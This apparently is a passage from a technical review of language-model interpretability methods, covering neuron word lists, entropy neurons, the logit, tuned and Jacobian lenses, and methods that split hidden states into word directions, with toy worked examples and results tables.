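| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Korean characters, mixtures of unrelated languages |

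Miyashita measured each direction's coherence as the average cosine similarity between the unembedding rows of its top 20 tokens. The old English spellings in Gemma scored highest, at 0.88. But the measure captures similar use rather than shared meaning. Korean characters in Qwen scored around 0.65 although they had little in common apart from their script, while a GPT-OSS direction for categories such as "Colours", "Ages" and "Batteries" scored only 0.10.

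Miyashita treats the directions as evidence of what each model was trained on. This is plausible, since a model must have learned old spellings from its training data, but the size of a singular value is a poor guide to how much such text there was. Miyashita's code doesn't subtract the average row before the decomposition, so a component that all rows share can produce a large singular value, even though adding the same amount to every logit has no effect on the probabilities.

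For each of these models, the SVD finds at most a few thousand directions, while the vocabulary has well over 100,000 tokens. Sparse coding of the same matrix can find more directions than there are dimensions.

### Neurons that the word lists misdescribe

More than 60% of the top words for GPT-2's neurons fit no theme. Geva and colleagues think the true share is lower, because annotators had to interpret word fragments and rare words without context, and spending an average of 8.5 minutes per neuron did not always help. But a neuron that takes part in several features would also have a mixed list, and readers can't distinguish the two explanations from the list alone. Neurons may still compare well with the alternatives. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) disputes the assumption that SAE features are much easier to understand than neurons,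 and researchers at Anthropic and Goodfire revisited single neurons in 2026.

Suppression is harder to see than promotion. Geva and colleagues compared the two in a 24-layer GPT-2, using the ten neurons with the largest outputs in each layer. When an MLP moved the model's final prediction into first place and it stayed there, the strongest push in its favour averaged 8.5 logits and the strongest push against it 4.9. When an MLP displaced the leading word, the strongest pushes for and against that word were nearly balanced, at 4.0 and 3.6. They conclude that words mostly lose first place because others overtake them. In the last two layers, however, some neurons pushed strongly against the leading word, so the words at the bottom of a neuron's ranked list matter most when the output is nearly settled.

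Some neurons adjust the model's confidence by promoting or suppressing words. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a neuron in Pythia 410M that suppresses common words and promotes rare ones. Because the model tends to overpredict common words, the neuron brings the output closer to how often each word occurs in general, which makes the model less confident. The neuron's word list alone would suggest a preference for rare words rather than this effect on confidence.

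Entropy neurons are the clearest failure of the word-list method, because they change the output while having almost no direct effect on any particular word. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Stolfo and colleagues studied six of these neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Their output vectors are unusually long, yet the unembedding matrix gives all words nearly the same score along them. This is possible because about a dozen of the matrix's 768 singular values are close to zero, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely along the corresponding directions.

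Their effect comes through the final normalization. Give the toy model a third coordinate that the unembedding matrix ignores, so that its final state is (2, 1, 0), and divide the state by its root mean square before computing the logits. An entropy neuron then adds (0, 0, 4):

| State | Root mean square | Probability of "dog" | "cat" | "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 1.29 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
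| (2, 1, 4) | 2.65 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

The neuron has scores of exactly zero for all three words. But it makes the state longer, so normalization shrinks every logit by the same factor. The ranking stays the same and the prediction becomes less certain. In a real model the scores would be tiny instead of zero, and sorting them would still produce a list of 30 top words. The sizes of the scores, but not their order, would show that the neuron barely promotes those words.

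To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the test with the normalization scale frozen. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but it removed much of the entropy neurons' effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. Direct logit attribution also freezes the scale, so it misses these neurons too. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in other models, including LLaMA-2 7B.

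Baroni and colleagues confirmed the explanation by removing the varying scale from GPT-2 Medium. Replacing the activations of the model's three strongest entropy neurons with their averages then no longer affected the loss. The altered model was also overconfident, although they suspect that disabling these neurons is only part of the reason.

One use of entropy neurons seems to be hedging. When Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the same 100 tokens twice in a row, the model became very confident during the second copy. When they kept one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its average on the first copy, the remaining entropy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model less certain that the repetition would continue.

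### Why early layers need a correction

Entropy neurons are easiest to study in the last layer, where only normalization and the unembedding matrix follow. In earlier layers, the same output vector can have a different effect. Suppose a later layer of the toy model responds to each unit of the third coordinate by adding (1, 0, 0). An early-layer neuron that writes (0, 0, 1) then promotes "dog", even though its word scores are all zero. Geva and colleagues suggested in 2020 that lower layers may not share the output layer's coordinates, which would explain why their word lists did not match the next word in those layers.

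The tuned lens can correct the score of word y by first multiplying v_j by its matrix A_ℓ, so the score becomes w_y · (A_ℓ v_j). In the example, a matrix that adds the third coordinate to the first turns (0, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 1), which gives "dog" a score of 1.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) applies this correction to a transformer designed to have neurons that are easy to interpret. In the middle layers, the neurons' outputs were unreadable with the plain unembedding matrix but readable with a tuned lens. Even then, only about half of the units decoded to a recognizable word category, although 78% of the MLP's inputs were clear detectors that switched on or off depending on the context. The units without a word category tended to represent abstract concepts, so an incoherent word list is weak evidence that a neuron has no clear function.

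The correction also loses part of the appeal of reading weights, because a researcher has to run many texts through the model to learn A_ℓ. Like the tuned lens, the corrected lists tend to skip ahead to the model's answer.

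## How does the Jacobian lens assign a direction to every word at every layer?

A tuned lens learns its word directions by matching the model's final output, so its readings can show the answer too early. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead measures how small changes to the hidden state at each layer affect the final state, and averages the results over many texts. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) to find the words a model is ready to output, whether or not it goes on to output them.

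### From small changes to word directions

Suppose we add a tiny vector δ to the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final state at position t. It can also alter the final states at later positions, because attention moves information forward. If δ is small enough, the change in the final state at position t′ is almost exactly

(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) · δ.

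The matrix in brackets is the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the final state changes with coordinate j of the earlier state.

This matrix describes one text and one pair of positions. The J-lens uses the average

J_ℓ = the average, over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t, of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the derivatives across 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to a model's pretraining data. They computed the derivatives by backpropagation, the procedure developers use to train networks. Each backward pass gives one row of every layer's matrix, so a passage needs as many backward passes as the state has dimensions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last layer sometimes made the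 readings noisier.

To read a state, the J-lens replaces all the later layers with this one matrix:

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

The formula also gives each word a direction at layer ℓ. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* writes out the normalization, with γ again standing for its learned weights, σ for the root mean square and w_y for the unembedding row of word y:

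score of y = (J_ℓᵀ (γ ⊙ w_y)) · h_ℓ / σ(J_ℓ h_ℓ).

Dividing by σ affects every word equally, so it doesn't change the ranking. The direction for word y is J_ℓᵀ (γ ⊙ w_y). Without the normalization weights, it is J_ℓᵀ w_y, which is the word's row in the matrix W_U J_ℓ.

This direction is also useful for steering, because a small change along it raises the word's average score more than any other change of the same length, if we again leave out the division by σ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) derives this from the fact that the average of many gradients is the gradient of the average.

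Suppose the toy model's later layers rotate every state by 90 degrees, from (x, y) to (−y, x). Layers only add to the residual stream, but they can still produce this rotation, for example by adding (−3, 1) to (2, 1) to get (−1, 2). The Jacobian of this rotation is the same for every text. Its rows are (0, −1) and (1, 0), and it also maps (2, 1) to (−1, 2).

| Word | Row of the unembedding matrix | Logit lens score | J-lens direction | J-lens score |
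|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | 2.0 | (0, −1) | −1.0 |
| cat | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.2 | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.4 |
| car | (0, 1) | 1.0 | (1, 0) | 2.0 |

The logit lens gives "cat", but the J-lens gives "car", which is what this model would output. At the earlier layer, (1, 0) is the direction for "car", although the unembedding matrix uses the same vector for "dog". In 2020, nostalgebraist pointed out that such a rotation would make the logit lens fail.

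### Why average over many texts?

The Jacobian for a single prompt combines a direction's general effect on the model's output with effects specific to that prompt. Suppose the toy model's later layers usually leave states unchanged, but one prompt in ten asks the model to answer every animal with a vehicle. For that prompt, the layers turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), which scores 1 for "car" and 0 for "dog". The average Jacobian over all ten prompts turns (1, 0) into (0.9, 0.1), which scores 0.9 for "dog", 0.78 for "cat" and 0.1 for "car".

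A high J-lens score for a word means that, across many contexts, states similar to the one being scored tend to make the model output that word, immediately or later in the text. The model may still never output it in the current text.

Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues, who averaged Jacobians over a handful of examples to get a linear map for a single relation. The map for "plays instrument", for example, turns the state for "Miles Davis" into one for "trumpet". *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) instead computes a nearly exact linear map for one input at a time, in models as large as Llama 3.3 70B. Such a map is much more accurate for its own text than an average could be, but it can't give a "dog" direction that holds across texts.

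Gurnee and colleagues also tried other ways of computing the average. One version counted only a state's effect on its own position, and another counted only its effect on later positions. In a third, they kept the attention weights fixed, so that a change to the state could affect the information attention moves but not which positions it comes from. The results were broadly similar. Averaging over just 10 prompts was already enough to do better than the logit lens and the tuned lens in their tests.

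### Three ranges of layers

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to silently work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the J-lens at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly". From earlier to later layers, the readings included "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, the readings switched to "edly", the next token of the sentence.

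The same pattern appeared across many texts. Up to about 38% of the model's depth, the readings were mostly noise. Between 38% and about 92%, they were often abstract concepts that appeared in neither the input nor the output. After that, they were the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle range the *workspace*, after a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialized processes at once.

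They located the boundaries with several measures. One was centered kernel alignment, which checks whether words with similar directions in one layer also have similar directions in another. It divided the layers into an early, a middle and a late block. Four other measures changed at roughly the same depths:

| Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top words include the model's predicted next token | Almost never | Slowly rising | Steep rise |
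| How far a few words stand out from the rest (excess kurtosis) | Hardly at all | Clearly | Less again |
| How often the top word stays the same at nearby positions, compared with shuffled positions | About chance | Well above chance | Falling towards chance |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that the word directions occupy | Small | Most | Higher still |

All of these measures depend on the J-lens, so they can't show whether the early layers lack readable content or the lens misses it. The last row is a reason to suspect that the lens misses it, because if all the word directions lie in a small part of the space, the lens can't detect anything outside that part.

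Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this problem and ran another experiment without the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' embeddings. As they changed the proportions of the blend, the hidden state in early layers moved gradually from one country to the other. In layers from about 38% of the depth onwards, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. So the model starts to process its input differently around that depth, but this doesn't rule out that a better lens could find something in earlier layers.

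The exact percentages may not carry over to other models. Gurnee and colleagues note that the transitions are more gradual in some of them, and that sampling only 25 layers made the boundaries look sharper than they are. A researcher can avoid the boundaries by choosing a layer well inside the middle range. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, took its readings at two thirds of the depth in all three of its models.

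### How it compares with the other lenses

One test prompt required the model to identify Mars and then give its color. In the middle layers, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but before 58% of the model's depth it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% onward, with "Mars" lower on its list.

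For a larger comparison, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to compute a known concept that is neither in the prompt nor the next word. The sets covered facts that take two steps to work out, foreign languages, arithmetic, rhymes, misspelled words and passages that evoke an unnamed idea. They counted a concept as recovered if its word was among a lens's top k words at any layer, and combined the results for many values of k into one score.

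The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and unnamed ideas but substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing for unnamed ideas and rhymes, where the researchers took the reading at a full stop or a line break and the next word was uninformative. Removing or exchanging J-lens directions also had larger effects on the model's output.

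These tests favor a lens that is readable in many layers, since one good layer is enough to count as a success. That seems reasonable for an auditor who plans to look through all the layers. But the J-lens's advantage may not extend to small, older models. According to *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, the logit lens does better than the J-lens at nearly every layer of GPT-2 small and medium.

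The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's actual next token, behind even the logit lens in most layers. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength, because the directions that best predicted the output were not the ones that best revealed how the model computed it. Their other results support this view. But this mismatch also means that researchers can't check a J-lens against the model's output, as they can with a tuned lens, and have to rely on prompts where they already know the intermediate concept.

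The comparison also helps explain the tuned lens's early readings. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's learned matrix was close to the identity, and removing its learned constant vector made its readings almost the same as the logit lens's. The constant is the same for every text, so the tuned lens made better predictions in these layers while making almost no use of the hidden state. This supports the suspicion that "the" at the top of an early reading reflects how common the word is rather than a prediction by the model.

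Word directions from the J-lens and the logit lens were almost perpendicular in the early layers. Their average cosine similarity rose to about 0.7 between 38% and 58% of the model's depth, yet the two lenses still rarely gave the same top word there.

### The reading as a forecast

The J-lens formula applies the average effect of small changes to an entire hidden state, and it is not obvious why this should produce sensible words. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain why it does by treating the result as a forecast of the model's upcoming final states.

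Let f(h) be the average of the final states from the current position onwards. If we wanted the best linear forecast of f(h), we would choose the matrix W and the vector b that minimize the average of ‖f(h) − (Wh + b)‖². The solution for the matrix is

W = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹.

A result published by the statistician Charles Stein in 1981 implies that this formula equals the average Jacobian if h has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. For example, if f(x) = x³ and x has mean 0 and variance 1, the slope at x is 3x², so the average slope is 3. When x is Gaussian, the best straight line also has a slope of 3. When x is always 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the best line has a slope of 1.

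On this account, J_ℓh is approximately the best linear prediction of the upcoming final states, up to a constant, and the J-lens's top words are words the model is likely to say soon. Because the prediction holds for texts in general, "nine" can rank high in a text where the model never writes it.

Real hidden states aren't exactly Gaussian, and no linear map can follow the curvature of f. Yan and colleagues estimated the error from each in the open model Qwen3-8B and found that both errors shrank towards the output. They attribute the poor J-lens readings in early layers to the larger errors there.

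Their account omits the difference between prediction and cause. The final states depend on the rest of the text as well as on h. Suppose an earlier mention of a car sets a coordinate of h to 1, and later attention copies "car" directly from that mention. In a regression, the coordinate would predict "car". But the Jacobian's entries for that coordinate would be zero, because changing it while leaving the earlier tokens alone has no effect on the output.

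This difference seems to matter in practice. Gurnee and colleagues also built a *template lens*, which applies Stein's result in reverse. It estimates a word's direction from the average hidden state in passages where that word would come next, without measuring causal effects. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer.

To find which pairs of positions contribute most to the average, Yan and colleagues then measured the strength of each pair by the squared size of its Jacobian. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. The strong pairs followed two patterns. In the first, which they call *short horizons*, a position was linked to itself or a close neighbour. In the second, which they call *sparse concepts*, a few positions affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones.

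If the weak pairs only add noise, leaving them out should improve the lens. To test this, they rebuilt the J-lens for Qwen3-8B from 200 texts, using a different selection of pairs each time. The table shows two measures, averaged over six tasks like those of Gurnee and colleagues. The first is the number of layers, counting back from the end, in which the top word is the actual next token. The second is the number of combinations of layer and position where the intermediate concept is among the top ten words.

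| Pairs of positions in the average | Layers showing the next token | Places showing the concept |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.7 |
| Strongest 50% | 0.98 | 18.6 |
| Strongest 20% | 1.00 | 22.1 |
| Strongest 10% | 1.00 | 22.0 |
| Strongest 1% | 0.98 | 16.5 |
| Each position with itself only | 1.00 | 17.1 |
| All except each position with itself | 0.63 | 15.0 |

Keeping the strongest 20% of pairs made the concept appear in 18% more places. Much of the gain came from the multilingual task, where the count rose from 40.1 to 48.4, and there was no improvement on two-step facts. Yan and colleagues also hoped to separate the two patterns, so that one lens would show the next token and another the concepts, but this failed because leaving out each position's effect on itself made both measures worse.

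On average, the lens ranked the actual next token first in only about one layer (first column). Its readings in the middle of the network are therefore poor forecasts of the next token, though they may reflect what the model tends to say over a longer stretch of text.

### The R-lens and the J++ lens

Researchers have since proposed many changes to the J-lens and related lenses, and *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) arranges the variants in a family tree. The R-lens and the J++ lens both aim to clean up the derivatives that go into the average.

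The R-lens addresses the noise in early layers. Backpropagation from the output to an early layer passes through almost the whole network, so errors can build up over more layers. The R-lens therefore changes how the backward pass treats three operations, using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its input. The model's own computation stays the same.

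One of these operations is normalization. Doubling a state doesn't change its normalized version, so the derivative in the direction of the state is zero. For the toy state (2, 1), the normalized state is (1.26, 0.63), but the Jacobian of the normalization step times (2, 1) is (0, 0). This is a problem for a lens that multiplies a Jacobian by a state. The R-lens treats the normalization divisor as a constant, as direct logit attribution does, and gets (1.26, 0.63). In a real model, only part of the state's contribution is lost, because the residual stream also carries the state around each normalization step.

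The other changes concern gated MLPs, which multiply two factors. For the product 3 × 2 = 6, multiplying each factor by its derivative and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12, twice the true value. The R-lens halves each term, which brings the total back to 6. It also treats part of the MLP's nonlinear function as a constant, so that the function just multiplies its input by a number.

All three changes ensure that multiplying an operation's matrix by its input gives the operation's actual output, but the R-lens matrix no longer measures the true effect of a small change in the input.

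The R-lens's developers compared it with the J-lens on open models by counting how often a known intermediate concept appeared among each lens's top ten words, averaged over layers and five kinds of prompt. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models, but it beat the J-lens in all the others, and its lead grew with model size. The lead was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. After "The athlete Michael Jordan", the R-lens showed "basketball" at layer 4, compared with layer 20 for the J-lens. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th.

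These results are good evidence that the noise in early J-lens readings comes at least partly from the method. They don't show that early layers do the same kind of work as the middle ones, because "basketball" may just be a word the model associates with the name. Some R-lenses in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of lens files, also have an advantage because they were selected for giving the best readings among several variants tried on each model.

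Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) announced the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates* in October. It keeps these changes to the backward pass and adds two steps. The ordinary J-lens gives every source position the same weight, although some positions have very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens instead groups similar hidden states at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard clusters that give poor readings. The second step filters out words that keep appearing for no good reason.

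The result is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it like the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it recovered intermediate concepts more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens, but they call the work preliminary. Both their method and Yan and colleagues' filter improve the lens by leaving out part of the data, which suggests that averaging equally over all positions was not the best choice. However, the learned weights make the directions depend on training as well as on measured effects, which brings back some of what the J-lens was meant to avoid.

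### What a first-order average misses

Using one matrix for every text has limits that better derivatives can't remove, because the matrix averages out effects that vary between prompts. If a direction makes the model more likely to output "car" in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero. The direction then contributes nothing to the score of "car", even though it affects the model's output in every context.

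Thresholds cause a different error. Suppose a later neuron in the toy model does nothing until the first coordinate exceeds 1, and then adds four times the excess to the second coordinate. It turns the state (2, 1) into (2, 5), and the model outputs "car". If only one state in ten exceeds the threshold, the neuron's average slope is 0.4 instead of 4, so the J-lens turns (2, 1) into (2, 1.8). The scores are then 2 for "dog", 2.68 for "cat" and 1.8 for "car", so the J-lens ranks the model's actual output last.

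Gurnee and colleagues describe further limits of using single tokens. The J-lens has no direction for "photosynthesis", which spans several tokens, and at best shows the fragment "phot". Like any list of top words, its readings also leave out how the words relate to one another. Some readings in the middle range make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether the cause is noise in the average, a concept without a one-token name, or something meaningful they fail to recognize.

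## Which methods split a representation into a sum of word directions?

The toy state (2, 1) equals 2 × dog + 1 × car, a sum that leaves out "cat", the word with the highest logit. It also equals 1.67 × cat + 0.67 × dog, where "cat" has the largest weight. Since both sums are exact, neither the state nor the ranking of words by logit determines a single sum, and every decomposition method needs a rule for choosing one.

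Few methods split a hidden state into a sum of word directions. The J-space decomposition expresses a small part of a state as a sum of J-lens word directions, and an experimental extension does the same with phrases. *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) presents a model designed to compute its final state as a sum of vectors tied to the input words, with no remainder. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) splits the rows of the unembedding matrix and the scores they produce, rather than the hidden state.

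### How to choose one sum

Any weight for "cat" from 0 to 1.67 gives an exact sum without negative weights, such as 1.2 × dog + 1 × cat + 0.4 × car. Choosing the fewest words excludes this three-word sum but leaves a tie between the two-word sums above. Choosing the smallest total weight selects "cat" and "dog" (2.33 against 3).

A real vocabulary has far too many combinations to check, so researchers usually build the sum one word at a time, a procedure known as pursuit. On the toy state it works as follows:

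1. Score every word against the state. "Cat" wins with 2.2.
2. Subtract 2.2 × cat, which leaves (0.24, −0.32).
3. Score every word against what is left. "Dog" gets 0.24, "cat" 0 and "car" −0.32. If weights can't be negative, "dog" comes next.
4. Refit both weights together. The result is 1.67 × cat + 0.67 × dog, with nothing left over.

If the method allowed negative weights, "car" would come second, because −0.32 is further from zero, and the result would be 2.5 × cat − 0.5 × car. In step 4, orthogonal matching pursuit computes the best weights exactly, while gradient pursuit saves time by only moving them in a direction that reduces the error.

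Pursuit can return a sum that equals the state exactly but doesn't match what the layers added. Suppose one layer added 1 × dog and another added 1 × car, giving (1, 1). "Cat" again has the highest score, at 1.4, and pursuit ends with 1.25 × cat + 0.25 × car. The risk is smaller when the directions are nearly perpendicular, but the directions of related words often aren't.

*Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) gives examples in which pursuit writes the vector of a Qwen 2.5 token as a weighted sum of eight other tokens' vectors. The sum for the Portuguese "várias" includes the Spanish "varias" and "diversas" and the English "various". The sum for the Chinese word for "reader" gives a weight of 0.147 to "readers" and 0.129 to "reader", but also 0.112 to "retail" and 0.107 to "visually". Pursuit adds whatever reduces the error, so the sum can include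 words unrelated to the token's meaning.

### The J-space decomposition

The J-lens, which measures a state's average effect on the final layer, gives one direction per token at every layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so here too a state equals many different sums of these directions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* therefore allows only nonnegative weights and at most k directions, where k is usually 25 or less. The J-space is the set of all states that equal such a sum. For any other state, the nearest point in the J-space is its J-space component, and the difference is the remainder. The paper approximates this component by gradient pursuit.

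The J-space is not a subspace like a line or a plane, because the sum of two points in it can lie outside it. If the toy model's word rows were its J-lens directions and k were 1, the J-space would be three rays, one through each word. Both 1 × dog and 1 × car would lie in this J-space, but their sum, (1, 1), would not. The nearest point to the state (2, 1) would be 2.2 × cat, and the remainder would contain 3% of the state's squared length.

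Gurnee and colleagues report that the sum is usually less repetitive than a list of top-scoring words. The toy state shows why. Once pursuit subtracts "cat", the score of "dog" drops from 2.0 to 0.24, because most of that score came from the overlap between the two.

The number of directions active at once was measured by adding J-lens directions until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. This comparison is necessary because pursuit can find vectors that partly match a state in any large set. In 4,096 dimensions, the best of 100,000 random directions would typically account for about half a percent of a state's squared length, and the best 25 together for nearly a tenth. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of active directions was close to zero in the first third of the layers, then levelled off at a median of about 25. At that number, the J-lens directions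 explained at most 10% more of the variance than random directions did.

Twenty-five directions can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words and checked which of them the J-lens ranked in its top 25 at each comma. With unrelated words, about six of those already read appeared in the top 25 somewhere in the middle layers, and only one or two at any single layer. With words from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including animals the model had not reached yet. When the category changed, the old words disappeared within a few items. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents the shared category through many of its members. But this test used the J-lens ranking, where related words can rise together just because their directions overlap, so a decomposition might have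 needed fewer of them.

### What the word directions leave out

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the features of a sparse autoencoder to find out what is in the remainder. For each feature, they measured the excess kurtosis of the vocabulary scores, which is high when a few words stand out from the rest. A feature for numeric limits and ranges had a kurtosis of 20.9, and its top tokens were forms of "limit" in several languages. Most features had far lower values. Those at 0.5 or below included features for the loop variable in code that counts down, the first digit of a page range in a citation, and section headings in academic papers. Even in the layers with the most word-like features, only about 15% of features passed the researchers' threshold, not counting those that mainly predict the next token.

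They describe the features outside the J-space as mostly syntax and bookkeeping. That is probably right, but the part of the state outside the J-space also contains most of what distinguishes one concept from another. For many concepts, they took the state just before Claude answered "Tell me about" the concept and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. The best sum of 16 J-lens directions explained a median of only 6–7% of the difference. They also built a probe for past tense and removed its J-space component. The remaining probe's output still rose by six standard deviations on past-tense sentences, even though the word "past" was far down the J-lens ranking. A state may therefore contain the information that a word names even when the word is missing from the decomposition.

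*VASAE* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream with one feature for each token in the vocabulary, and adds a loss term that pulls the features towards the token embeddings. Because the features can move away from the fixed embeddings, a sum of features can fit the states better than a sum of embeddings would. However, a feature's name is reliable only to the extent that the feature stays similar to the embedding it came from. And in a model with separate input and output matrices, a feature near the embedding of "dog" needn't make the model more likely to output "dog".

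### Sparse Readout Prism

Sparse Readout Prism (SRP) applies a sparse autoencoder to the unembedding matrix instead of to hidden states. It writes the row of each token v as

w_v = μ + z_v,1 d_1 + z_v,2 d_2 + … + r_v,

where μ is the average row, the d_i are learned directions called readout features, the z_v,i are the token's weights on them, and r_v is the residual. Taking the inner product with a state h̃ that a lens has prepared for the unembedding matrix gives

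score of v = h̃ · μ + z_v,1 (h̃ · d_1) + z_v,2 (h̃ · d_2) + … + h̃ · r_v.

In the toy model, suppose the readout features are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the offset μ is zero. The row for "cat" is then 0.8 times the first feature plus 0.6 times the second, and its logit for the state (2, 1) splits into 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6 + 0.6. The weights 0.8 and 0.6 describe the word "cat" and are the same for every text, so they don't show whether the state is a sum of the "dog" and "car" directions or of the "cat" and "dog" directions. In the J-space decomposition, the weights describe the state instead.

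He et al. demonstrate SRP on the text "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". The logit lens on Qwen3.5-2B gives "bug" a logit 20.37 higher than "insect". The offset cancels out in this difference, leaving feature contributions that add up to 20.43 and a residual contribution of −0.06. The leading features have top tokens related to software defects, so SRP indicates which sense of "bug" the score depends on, which the score alone does not show.

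The sum is exact only because it includes the residual, so the useful test is how well the features do without it. He and colleagues compared SRP with six simpler ways of approximating the rows on 8,009 logit differences from six models. They counted a difference as covered if the approximation favored the right token and was off by less than half.

| Method | Covered | Median relative error |
|---|---|---|
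| SRP | 76.5% | 10.1% |
| Ridge regression on the 128 nearest rows | 62.6% | 28.9% |
| k-means dictionary, 65,536 directions | 58.8% | 36.4% |
| k-means dictionary, 16,384 directions | 53.1% | 46.0% |
| Nearest cluster center | 43.0% | 57.1% |
| Weighted average of the nearest rows | 34.3% | 66.8% |
| Principal components (256) | 25.2% | 75.4% |

SRP beat the strongest alternative on every model, by 8.9 to 17.3 percentage points. It did worse on close comparisons, which are often the ones a researcher most wants to explain. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the features favored the right token in 94% of comparisons between the top token and the fifth, but in only 82% of those between the top two. The explanations are also long. A row can use up to 256 features, and accounting for 80% of the contributions took a median of 65 to 107, depending on the model.

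To test SRP on word senses, He and colleagues used sentences with labelled senses of ambiguous words. The row for "bug" is always the same, but states from sentences about insects and software align with different features. For each sense, they picked the eight features whose contributions best distinguished it in training sentences, then assigned each new sentence to the sense whose features had the largest total contribution. Average accuracy was 90% for Qwen3.5-2B, 92% for Qwen3.5-9B and 80% for a Llama model, compared with about 41% when they shuffled the training labels. A simple classifier that used the whole state scored 96%, 97% and 92%. SRP's features therefore keep most of the state's sense information in a form that is easier to inspect.

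A harder test replaces the model's unembedding matrix with the reconstructed rows. The new matrix gave the same top token as the original on 90% of held-out states for Ministral-3-8B but only 33% for Gemma-4-E2B, although it explained 83% of the variance in Gemma's rows. A smaller dictionary explained less of that variance (71%) but kept the top token more often (62%). An error in a row affects token scores only to the extent that it aligns with the states the row scores, and the average error over all rows doesn't measure this. To address the problem, He and colleagues had added a training term for the top token's score, but it evidently wasn't enough for Gemma.

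As with ordinary sparse autoencoders, another training run can divide the rows differently. When two runs on Qwen3.5-2B agreed on a group of related tokens for one side of a comparison such as "bug" against "insect", a third run recovered 72–75% of the group. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct the same score from different features. The features within one dictionary stay fixed, so He and colleagues can compare lenses fitted on English and Chinese text.

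### Models built as sums

The methods so far take an ordinary transformer and look for a sum afterwards. A Backpack language model computes its final state as a sum in the first place. It has several *sense vectors* for every word in its vocabulary, 16 in most of the experiments. The final state at position i is

o_i = the sum, over input positions j up to i and senses s, of α_s,i,j × C(x_j)_s,

where C(x_j)_s is sense vector s of the word at position j and α_s,i,j is a nonnegative weight. An ordinary transformer reads the text and computes these weights. The model then multiplies o_i by the unembedding matrix, with no further layers in between.

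Suppose a toy Backpack has one sense per word, with sense vectors (0.5, 2.5) for "pet" and (3, 0) for "barks". With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the final state is again (2, 1). The logit of "dog" is 2.0, of which "barks" contributes 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and "pet" contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The weighted sum equals the state exactly, and an analyst doesn't have to choose a decomposition, because the model used these weights to compute the state.

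The words in this sum come from the input, while the J-space sum uses words the model might output. But multiplying a sense vector by the unembedding matrix shows which output words it promotes. In a Backpack, these scores are exact for every text, apart from scaling by the sense's weight. Hewitt and colleagues found that the senses specialized without labels. For "science", one sense promotes "fiction" and "denial", another promotes "settled", and a third promotes "replication" and "citation". Sense 3 often promotes words that complete a common phrase, such as "rate" after "interest", and sense 12 promotes related words for almost every input.

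The cost is a larger model. Hewitt and colleagues compared a Backpack with a transformer of the same design as the one that computes its weights:

| | Backpack | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 170 million | 124 million |
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 20.1 | 20.2 |
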